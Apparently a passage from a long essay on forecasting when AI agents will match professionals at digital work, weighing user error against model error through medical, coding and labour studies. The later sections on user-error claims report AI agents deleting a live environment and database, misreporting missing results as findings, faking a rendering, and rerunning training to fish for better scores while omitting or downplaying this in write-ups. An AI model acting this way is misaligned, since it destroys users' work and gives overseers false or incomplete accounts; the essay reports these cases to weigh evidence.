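| Written dealings with clients and colleagues | 40% | Guess | 15% | 30% |
| Weighted success | | | 61% | 48% |

The weighted success rate in the first economy is 0.35 × 74 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.20 × 69 + 0.05 × 16 + 0.10 × 25 + 0.15 × 40 = 61%. In the second it is 48%. The AI is equally able in both economies, but it succeeds at most digital work only in the first.

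The model question uses a different total, the share of hours spent on kinds of work in which AI does better on average. If we treat a success rate above 50% as a rough sign that AI does better, that share is 70% in the first economy and 40% in the second. The sign is rough because a few serious errors can outweigh many small successes.

This total can also jump. If success in written dealings rose from 40% to 55%, the second economy's weighted success rate would rise only from 48% to 53%, but the share of hours in which AI leads would go from 40% to 70%. The model question divides work into 20 kinds, which makes such jumps smaller, but a forecaster should still look for large categories in which AI is just short of leading. The question also leaves out live conversation, so the mix of work it counts is probably closer to the first economy than one would guess from people's calendars.

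### What outsiders leave out

A common objection is that the people who draw up such tables don't know what other people do all day. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* tries to cover the range of non-physical jobs and the skills they require, but says its list probably has "gaping holes". GOLIKEHELLMACHINE's *Who is Work For?* (2026), by a writer with more than two decades in training and operations, argues that AI researchers barely notice work that AI can't do. Some of its examples, such as clearing blocked sewers, are physical and don't affect a forecast about digital work. The criticism is more relevant to work such as chasing an approval or finding out why a client has stopped replying.

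AI may also create more of this work. The Irish Times suggests that when AI increases output, people may have to do more coordinating and deciding.

A forecaster can test how much work the table would have to omit to change the answer. In the first economy, suppose the table omits some work that AI does badly. If that work takes up 20% of all hours, the share of hours in which AI leads falls from 70% to 56%. The omitted work would have to take up about 29% of all hours before AI no longer led in most of them. In the second economy, AI already leads in less than half of the hours, so adding work it does badly would not change the answer.

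The best way to find the missing work is to ask people who do the job. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, knew exactly what his own tasks involved when he tried to automate them in February. AI failed at all of them, but Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

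## Measuring how much of an error comes from the user

When an AI gets the infusion-pump quote wrong, a colleague may say that the account manager should have asked for it differently. A single dispute like this is hard to settle, but experiments can measure how much results change on average when the model stays the same and the user or the set-up changes.

One of the largest gaps between AI models working alone and people using them comes from an Oxford study of medical self-assessment by Bean and colleagues, with 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. A forecaster who knew only the first figure would badly overestimate how well patients do when they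 consult a chatbot at home. Part of the 60-point gap should still be attributed to the models, because a good doctor doesn't need patients to describe their symptoms well.

### Three results to keep apart

A forecaster would ideally have three results for the same model on the same tasks:

- with the best known set-up, in which specialists write the prompts and choose the tools
- with a trained user
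- with an ordinary user

Most studies measure only two of them. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, measured the first and the third. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference material. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors who had GPT-4 therefore fell 24 points short of a perfect score. If they had simply handed in GPT-4's own answers, they would have fallen 8 points short. Better use of the same model would have removed 16 of the 24 points, or 67% of the shortfall. In general,

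*share removed* = (*B* − *O*) / (100 − *O*),

where *O* is the ordinary user's result in percent and *B* is the result with a better user or set-up. What remains is the model's own shortfall, at least until somebody finds a better set-up. The 67% is a rough estimate, since GPT-4's lead over the doctors without it had a margin of error from 2 to 30 points.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but their trial didn't test any of these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up on the first with a custom version of GPT-4 whose built-in instructions told it how to work with a clinician, which should have made prompting skill matter less. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with this AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But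 clinicians using it still didn't clearly do better than the AI alone, so poor prompts probably explain only part of the gap.

### What people don't tell the AI, and what they ignore

In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respond to vague complaints. One imaginary patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin shot. Across four such cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs. When instructed briefly to ask questions first, they never gave advice that early. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication.

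A patient who doesn't know that diabetes matters here has little reason to mention it, so an important part of a doctor's job is to ask. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors who had only read the referral letter and taken the patient's history reached the same diagnosis they eventually accepted in 66 of 80 cases. If a forecast compares AI with a professional who would have asked, the missing fact should count against the AI.

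Users can also fail to make full use of good answers. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated), 101 doctors each did six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. AI help raised their scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it, and those who wrote more messages did no better.

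The doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. A person and an AI can make different mistakes, so the model working alone is not always the best set-up known.

Telling people to trust the AI more would fix some errors and cause others. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly without AI and 82.6% with it. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time. With a supporting citation, this rate rose from 34% to 77%, but the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. At those rates, citations improve accuracy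 only if the AI is the one who is right in more than about 57% of the cases where only one of the two is right.

### Better prompts and set-ups

Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt that told it to look at its finished GDPval documents, test for blank pages and cut-off text, compare the result with the request and open the final files. With this prompt, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

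Patwardhan and colleagues attribute a five-percentage-point rise in GPT-5's win rate against professionals to the prompt, though they also improved the scaffold by having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. If the win rate started at the 39% they report elsewhere, the rise closed about 8% of the gap to 100%.

Few office workers would write such a prompt, but a company can build it into its product so that its users benefit without learning to write one. Gains from expert prompting therefore partly show what ordinary users will get later.

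*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of a better model from that of better prompts. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator, using at least ten prompts each. The researchers randomly assigned each person either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. They then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the improvement that DALL-E 3's own users had achieved. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote once they saw what the newer model could do.

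These image models are old, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the 49% to office work in 2026. A firm can still use the method by saving this year's prompts and running them on next year's model to see how much of any improvement depends on staff changing their prompts.

Automatic help can also make results worse. A third group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, which removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that in medicine, a prompt asking for complete recommendations helped general models but hurt specialist medical systems, probably because those already had carefully written instructions. So a prompt that works well with one system doesn't show what another system's users are doing wrong.

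### The developers who were slower with AI

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known case in which people blamed the users. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. For AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

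There was little sign that inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but METR gave them basic training, and those with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others. The developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons are weak with only 16 people, and Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out that better prompts or more computing power per task would have helped.

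The trial does point to another user error: using AI when it slows the work down. Developers were free not to use AI even on tasks that allowed it, so better judgement about when to use it could have avoided the slowdown, even if better prompting couldn't. Their mistaken belief that they were working faster helps to explain why they kept using it.

METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits it cut the time by 4%, with a margin from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do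 without it.

The follow-up can't show whether better models or more practised users made the difference, because both changed. One developer from the first trial attributes most of the difference to the models, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that later models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 needed vastly less guidance.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. People with more AI experience reported larger gains. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers were in 2025, reported the smallest. Skilled users who say that everybody could get the same gains with practice may be right, but their reports are weak evidence without a measurement.

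### Novices, experts and training

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest comparison of novices and experts, covering about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how well the user understood the task. Verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 15% of sessions with novices and 28–33% of sessions with users of intermediate or higher expertise. At least partial success occurred in 77% of sessions with novices and 91–92% of the others.

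Expertise here means knowing the subject, not knowing how to write prompts. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value, but experts may still have chosen easier problems within those groups. The model also judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well could have made its user look more knowledgeable.

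The formula gives very different answers for these studies.

| Measure | Ordinary or novice use | Better use | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct condition identified, Oxford study | under 34.5% | 94.9% (models alone) | at least 92% |
| Diagnostic score, Goh's trial | 76% | 92% (GPT-4 alone) | 67% |
| At least partial success, Anthropic | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate or better) | 61–65% |
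| Verified success, Anthropic | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate or better) | 15–21% |
| Win rate, GDPval | 39% | 44% (better prompt) | 8% |

Two of the rows describe the same Claude Code sessions. More knowledgeable users would prevent well over half of the complete failures but remove at most about a fifth of the shortfall from verified success. Part of that shortfall comes from sessions that went well but left no hard evidence. The "user's share" of errors therefore depends on the standard of success, which anyone quoting the figure needs to state.

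Experience with AI seems to matter less than knowledge of the subject. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users, and three points more often when both groups did the same kinds of task. The smaller gap may still overstate the benefit of practice, since people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

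*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a randomised experiment. Participants used AI to study a technical field, and their gains depended on how well they drew out, filtered and checked its answers. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict the gains. The two findings may be compatible, because people learning a new field have little subject knowledge to use.

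If skill with AI matters, training should help, but most trials of training involve students and measure what they learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial with 95 undergraduates studying construction engineering. On a later test, those who used AI with a structured method for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while those who used AI without the method scored 0.09 higher.

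The students took that test without AI, so their scores are weak evidence of the quality of work they would produce with it. In another trial in the review, young programmers did 1.67 standard deviations better while they had an AI assistant, but no better on a test without it immediately afterwards.

Short lessons change how students use AI. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that students in a university programming course wrote better prompts for learning after brief instruction, and *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that pupils aged about 13 to 15 managed their use of AI better after a workshop. Trials that train office workers and then measure their work are much rarer, so the trained user's result is the least certain of the three, although it is probably the one an employer most wants to know.

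### Whether better models need less skilled users

Jahani and colleagues offer a simple theory of what happens as models improve. If users put as much effort into their prompts as is worthwhile for them, the quality of the result is

*Q* = 1 − *k* / (*θs*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *s* is the user's skill and *k* is the cost of effort. Suppose *k* is 0.05, an ordinary user's skill is 0.5 and a trained user's is 0.8.

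| Model's ability | Ordinary user | Trained user | Gap | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 37.5% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 93.75% | 3.75 points | 37.5% |

When the model's ability doubles, the benefit of training users falls by half in percentage points. But the model makes half as many errors, so training removes the same share of them. People who say that prompting skill is becoming less important and people who say that it still explains many of the errors could both be right.

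Some evidence suggests that users need less skill with newer tools. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared a coding agent with an ordinary chatbot among 59 computer science students. The agent hid differences in the students' background skill, and its users needed about 6 prompts for the first task, while chatbot users needed about 12. AI can also ask users for details they leave out. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a health assistant that asked for context over the model it was built from. Their preference doesn't tell us whether they got more accurate answers.

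But the students who used the agent understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. They needed about 7 prompts for the follow-up task, compared with about 5 for the chatbot users. A firm that measured only the first task would conclude that the user's skill no longer mattered.

People also give better models harder work. The estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% in the seven months Anthropic studied. Users still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Success rates rose for software workers and for everyone else, but the five-point gap between the two groups didn't change. If a coding background were rapidly becoming less valuable, the gap should have narrowed even in that short time.

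Users' failure rates are also hard to interpret because some users attempt harder work. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) finds that fluent users have more failures than novices, with at least one sign of failure in 64% of their conversations. They attempt more complex tasks, and novices often accept an answer without noticing that it lacks what they need. *SWE-chat* (2026) finds that the most common kind of coding-agent user keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Among the 50 worst sessions it examined, the usual problems were a user error, interrupting the agent too early, and a model error, doing something unrelated to the request.

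The comparison covering the longest period comes from medicine. In 2024, doctors using GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone, and doctors using the far stronger GPT-5.4 still scored below many AI systems alone. The tests were too different to show whether the gap had grown or shrunk. But as models improve, a larger share of errors could come from people ignoring good advice, even if the total number of errors falls.

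The model question should use the result with the best known set-up, since specialists may spend a month preparing the agent and nobody edits its work. A forecast of how offices will use AI should start from the ordinary user's result. Either way, the correction should come from a study of similar work. The medical-equipment quote is a written request with attachments, so GDPval is a much better guide to it than the Oxford study. Removing 8% of the shortfall would raise the 74% success rate on such tasks by about two points, and by less if newer models already check their own files.

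## Judging a claim that the error was the user's

Even a forecaster who knows how much better prompts help on average still has to judge whether a particular failure was the user's fault. Suppose the AI quotes the full price for the 40 infusion pumps, although the firm promised this client a discount in March. The account manager concludes that AI can't prepare quotes, and a colleague replies that somebody should have told it about the discount. Forecasters will be too optimistic if they always accept such explanations and too pessimistic if they never do.

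### Why one failure proves little

Soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, people began publishing its mistakes. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that sampling a model's answers can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. It may also fail because the prompt is badly written or the settings are unsuitable.

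Repeating the question doesn't always help. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next word. A participant in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, points out that GPT-3 could then give the same wrong answer every time, even to a question it would almost always get right if it generated several answers and chose the best. Some of the mistakes in circulation came about this way.

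People also keep citing failures after newer models have overcome them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a 2017 study that altered a reading test to mislead AI models, and the best model's score fell from 81 to 39. Later papers cited the result as a limit of current systems, although a 2019 model scored 69 on the same altered test. Bowman also sampled ten papers on models' weaknesses from a 2021 conference, and none examined a model newer than summer 2019.

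If people keep writing questions until the model gets one wrong, and the test includes only the questions it missed, the model scores zero however good it is. A collection of AI mistakes on social media also includes only failures.

Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best model available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The rule matters less for successes, because researchers usually repeat them on newer models and rarely do the same with failures.

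### Why the excuse can't always be right

If a bad prompt can explain every failure, no result can count against the claim that AI can do the task. The claim is then unfalsifiable, so the fact that no result has refuted it is no reason to believe it.

A claim that the user's prompt caused an error becomes useful when someone tests it. Critics had found that GPT-3 gave serious answers to nonsense questions, and a defender wrote a prompt that told it to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tried a version of this prompt on new questions, with three examples to help the model, and published every result. GPT-3 now made a different kind of error. It dismissed three meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to several easy ones.

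Before Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, two-thirds of the coauthors they surveyed said that the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run, according to R&D World. The later run with GPT-5.6 Sol used a different scaffold, Codex, but made nearly all the same mistakes. One rerun makes this excuse much less plausible, though it can't rule it out.

Sol also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it couldn't use. The agent could check its remaining money and time at any point, and planning within a budget is part of a researcher's job, which weakens a defense that blames the size of the budget.

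Another common excuse is that the AI lacked information. Owen and Bye tested this in their study of whether AI can make research discoveries. After Fable 5 failed to match the result of a human paper, they gave it the paper's text, and it still fell short.

### Use error and moral crumple zones

Makers of medical devices have long faced the same question. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0 into an infusion pump, the maker could call it the nurse's mistake. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, instead uses the neutral term "use error". This is an action or omission by the user that meets four conditions:

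- the manufacturer didn't expect it
- it led to a result the user didn't expect
- a fault in the device was not the only cause
- it did or could cause harm

The FDA tells makers to look for such errors and design against them, including errors from uses they could have anticipated but didn't consider. It makes an exception only for "abnormal use", which means deliberate recklessness, rule-breaking or sabotage that no reasonable design could prevent.

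According to the FDA, the best remedy is a design that makes the error impossible, followed by a safeguard such as an alarm. Warnings and training come last, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand. If users make serious errors in a test, the maker has to show that any "additional training" works, not just promise to provide it. Test participants must resemble real users and get the same training, and the maker's own employees normally can't take part.

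Telling a user "You should have prompted it better" implies that more training would have prevented the error. By the FDA's standard, that claim needs evidence from ordinary users, and a demonstration by the AI company's own staff wouldn't be enough.

Blaming the user can also hide what went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of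 Air France Flight 447.

Amazon blamed user error for two recent outages. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. A senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that the cause was badly configured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

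Both accounts can be true. The access controls explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. A human engineer with the same excessive permissions could have deleted it too, so we should ask whether a competent one would have. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The FDA prefers this kind of safeguard to training, but it also adds to the human work needed to use the agent.

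In March 2026, Amazon also attributed an outage in its online shop to user error. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference later disappeared. A human adviser might have trusted the same wiki page, so the outage is weak evidence that AI gives worse advice than people do. But the AI's advice was wrong, and Amazon has a reason to play that down because it sells AI coding tools.

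### Five tests for a user-error claim

A forecaster can put five questions to anyone who says that the user caused a failure:

1. Would a competent person given the same brief have succeeded, or asked for what was missing? If so, the AI did worse than a professional would have. If the person would have made the same mistake, the brief was at fault.
2. Can the claimant state the correction before the rerun? Once people have seen the result, they can always find something in the prompt to blame. The correction should also be general. "Check for earlier promises to the client" could go into the agent's standing instructions, but "take off 8%" gives away the answer to one quote.
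3. Does the correction work over several runs and on fresh tasks? A prompt that someone has adjusted until it fixes one failure may do nothing for the next task, or make it worse.
4. Could an ordinary user have known to make the correction, without first seeing the failure? If only a specialist would think of it, the rerun shows what AI can do but not what most offices will get from it.
5. Did the model report its result truthfully? People can only correct errors they know about.

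Several runs are necessary because a claimant who keeps trying will often get lucky. An AI that succeeds at a task only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least four times is less than 1%, compared with 92% for an AI that succeeds 90% of the time. A single success may still be enough for work where somebody can easily pick out the good attempt.

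AI models can exploit luck in the same way and fail to report it. In Owen and Bye's study, the transcripts show both models recognised that repeating training runs would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A manager who read either write-up would have had no reason to ask for a correction.

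### The tests applied to three failures

In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI, a token budget that was too low left more than a fifth of the runs without an answer. The agent presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, which was false even if the mistake was honest. A competent researcher would have investigated why the answers were missing. Hong and colleagues couldn't have known in advance which setting the agent would get wrong. "Find out why runs fail before interpreting them" would be a fair correction because it applies to every experiment, but nobody has published a rerun with it.

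The AI made this error, which is also an example of what Bowman warns about. As the user of the models it was testing, GPT-6 Astra gave them a bad set-up and concluded that they lacked ability.

GPT-5.5's bathroom design is an even clearer failure by the AI. The client supplied a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements, and asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. The Center for AI Safety calls GPT-5.5's picture faked because GPT-5.5 made it with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. It is hard to blame the brief, since a freelancer had completed the project from it, or the set-up, since GPT-5.5 had up to 24 hours and suitable 3D software.

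Telling the agent to make the pictures from the 3D model might have fixed the error. But few clients would think to ask for this, and a client who looked only at the picture wouldn't know anything was wrong. By Bowman's rule, a forecaster should also note that GPT-5.5 was already well behind Fable 5 in July 2026, so its failure is weak evidence about the best agents today.

The third case is harder to judge. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community for people learning data skills, was using Claude Code to set up a second website. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against putting it on the same infrastructure as his existing site, but he thought separate systems weren't worth the cost or trouble. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems, and he forgot to supply the state file, which describes what already exists. Claude was supposed to remove duplicates,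 but it deleted the live site, including a database with years of course records.

Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's support staff. According to Nolan, he blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and letting it make changes without the usual safety checks. His correction would be to supply the state file and have a person approve every deletion, which is both specific and general enough. Claude Code already has settings that make the agent ask for permission, but some programmers let it act alone to save time.

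Even so, the user and the agent share responsibility, because a careful engineer would probably have asked before deleting a database. Grigorev told Rootly that he teaches Terraform and felt comfortable with it, and he still forgot the state file, so ordinary users could easily forget it too. Claude did give good advice at the start, and Nolan's account mentions no false report from it. A test on copies of the system could show whether the agent reliably succeeds when it has the state file.

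### How far a failure should move the forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI can do some task. "Can do" here means that it succeeds 70% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time with a corrected one. An AI that can't do the task still succeeds 5% of the time by luck. The first attempt fails. This had a probability of 0.3 if the AI can do the task and 0.95 if it can't, so the chance that it can is now

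(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.56, or about 32%.

A colleague blames the prompt, states a correction and reruns the task. If the AI fails again, the chance falls to

(0.32 × 0.1) / (0.32 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.95), or about 5%.

If it succeeds, the chance rises to about 90%.

Suppose that, before the rerun, the forecaster sees an even chance that the colleague is right and the first prompt was so bad that any AI would have failed. The probability of failure is then 0.65 if the AI can do the task (halfway between 0.3 and 1) and 0.975 if it can't. The first failure lowers the forecast only to 50%.

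| How the forecaster treats the first failure | After it | If the corrected rerun fails | If the corrected rerun succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it in full | 32% | 5% | 90% |
| Gives the excuse an even chance | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| Excuses it, and every later failure | 60% | 60% | 96% |

The forecasters in the first two rows disagree by 18 points after the first failure but by only about five after the rerun, so they would do better to run the corrected test than to argue about whether the error was the user's.

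The forecaster in the last row can only become more confident. At 60%, this person should expect the rerun to succeed 56% of the time, and so to end up at about 80% on average. Anyone who expects that should already be at 80%, so the stated 60% can't be an honest summary of the evidence.

These results depend on the correction being good. If even an AI that can do the task would fail 40% of corrected reruns, a second failure lowers the forecast from 32% to about 17%, rather than 5%. Repeating the calculation for each of ten failed runs with the same faulty prompt would also be a mistake, because one fault may have caused them all.

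### Which failures to count

A forecaster predicting what AI is able to do may excuse an error that a better prompt or set-up would correct, but one predicting how AI will perform in actual use has to count it, because real users will make the same mistake. Human workers must get the same allowance for their own errors.

To excuse an error properly, the forecaster reruns the task with the user's mistake corrected and counts the new result. Suppose the AI and the account manager each write 100 quotes, and the firm would accept 70 of the AI's and 75 of the manager's. Missing facts caused ten of the AI's failures and eight of the manager's. When both redo those quotes with the facts supplied, the AI gets six of its ten right and the manager gets seven of the eight.

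| Comparison | AI | Account manager |
|---|---|---|
| Use: count every error | 70% | 75% |
| Ability: rerun both with the missing facts | 76% | 82% |
| Unfair: rerun only the AI | 76% | 75% |

The AI scores higher than the manager only when the manager doesn't get the same second chance. Dropping the AI's ten failures from the total would also overstate its success rate, at 70 out of 90, or 78%, because that assumes the AI does as well on those quotes as on the rest.

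A forecaster should check successes in the same way. If an AI writes a perfect price quote because the user hinted at the discount or chose the best of ten attempts, the forecaster should ask whether an ordinary user would have done the same.

A use forecast for 2029 should count only the user errors that people will still make then. Some may disappear as products start asking for missing facts or refusing to delete a live database without approval. A forecaster who excludes these errors should have evidence that the safeguards work with ordinary users.

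Under the model question, specialists have to make any general corrections during their month of preparation, and no excuse after the test changes the result. If the agent sends the pump client a quote at full price during the test, the failure counts, even if somebody finds a better prompt the next day.

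## Putting a number on the forecast and revising it

The model question's deadline is the end of 2029. The worked forecast below moves every date in the question a year earlier, so the deadline becomes 31 December 2028. AI agents still have to produce more valuable work on average than typical professionals, in kinds of work that take up more than half of the hours.

The starting point first needs correcting because Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), compared with July's record of 15.8%. In the same table, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 21.3%. If the odds of success had kept growing at their pace up to July, the record would have been about 35% by November. A steady gain in percentage points would have made it about 23%.

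*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) warns against extrapolating the doubling of a score that can't exceed 100%. If it doubled every three months, a score of 41.3% would reach 83% in February and 165% in May. In the same month, Hong found that Fable 5.2 still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Three scenarios

The forecast needs a pace of progress on ordinary digital work over the next two years.

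- Slow: the odds of success double in two years, which is roughly the pace Mertens and colleagues measured up to 2025. This could happen if computing power runs short or governments impose a pause.
- Middle: the odds quadruple, as they would if METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic carried over to office work.
- Fast: the odds grow 16-fold, because AI does much of the research that improves it.

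The section on types of task gives a guessed success rate of 40% for written dealings with clients. By the end of 2028, that rate rises to 57% in the slow scenario, 73% in the middle one and 91% in the fast one. The rate for open-ended research and planning rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 84% in the same three scenarios.

The model question compares average value, so AI could win more than half of the comparisons and still not meet the standard. The starting rates are also partly guesses. For both reasons, the chance that AI meets the standard is well below 100% even in the fast scenario.

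The agent then needs the context. In the model question it starts with the same information as the professional, so the forecaster only has to judge whether the agent's access works and whether it finds and uses that information. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of meeting the standard with full context | Chance that the agent gets and uses the context | Contribution |
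|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 25% | 85% | 6.4 points |
| Middle | 45% | 55% | 90% | 22.3 points |
| Fast | 25% | 85% | 95% | 20.2 points |
| Total | 100% | | | about 49% |

The middle row, for example, is 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.90 = 22.3%. With the original deadline of 2029, the chances of meeting the standard might rise to 35%, 70% and 90%, and the total would be about 59%.

A forecaster who disagrees with one of these inputs can see how much it matters by changing it and leaving the others alone.

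| Input | Change | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the standard | 15 points lower or higher in every scenario | 35% or 62% |
| Pace of progress | 15 points of probability moved from fast to slow, or from slow to fast | 40% or 58% |
| Context | 10 points lower in every scenario, or certain | 43% or 54% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the chance of meeting the standard. Better evidence on how often AI and professionals make serious mistakes would probably improve it more than better evidence on the much-debated pace of progress.

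### The use forecast

The use forecast needs its own question: at the end of 2028, will AI be producing the final version of most digital work in the United States, measured by the hours it took people in 2025, while people only request and check it? The scenarios and the chances of meeting the standard can stay as they are. Context is much less certain here, because most firms would have to open their records to the AI and set it up properly. Firms would also have to decide to hand the work over, which adds a step to the forecast.

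| Scenario | Probability | Meets the standard | Most firms supply the context | Firms hand over most of the work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 0.1 points |
| Middle | 45% | 55% | 45% | 15% | 1.7 points |
| Fast | 25% | 85% | 65% | 35% | 4.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | | | about 7% |

So a forecaster can give about a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most digital work better than a typical professional by the end of 2028, but only a 7% chance that it will be doing most of that work by then.

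Other evidence also points to a low figure. The expert panel's median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the starting level at 4.1%. If digital work takes up a third of all hours, 18% is equivalent to a little over half of digital work. But the forecast is for a later date, and it is about AI assisting with work, which is much less than doing it.

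The RLI's projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study carried out with Upwork, finds that demand for freelancers there is shifting between kinds of work rather than simply disappearing, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. We can infer little from this about freelancers whose work has nothing to do with AI.

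### Two mistakes in the arithmetic

Estimating one overall probability for each step and multiplying them gives a much lower forecast than working through the scenarios. Averaged over the scenarios, the chance of meeting the standard is 53.5%, the chance that most firms supply the context is 45.5%, and the chance that they hand over the work is 17%. The product is 4.1%, whereas the scenarios give 6.6% before rounding.

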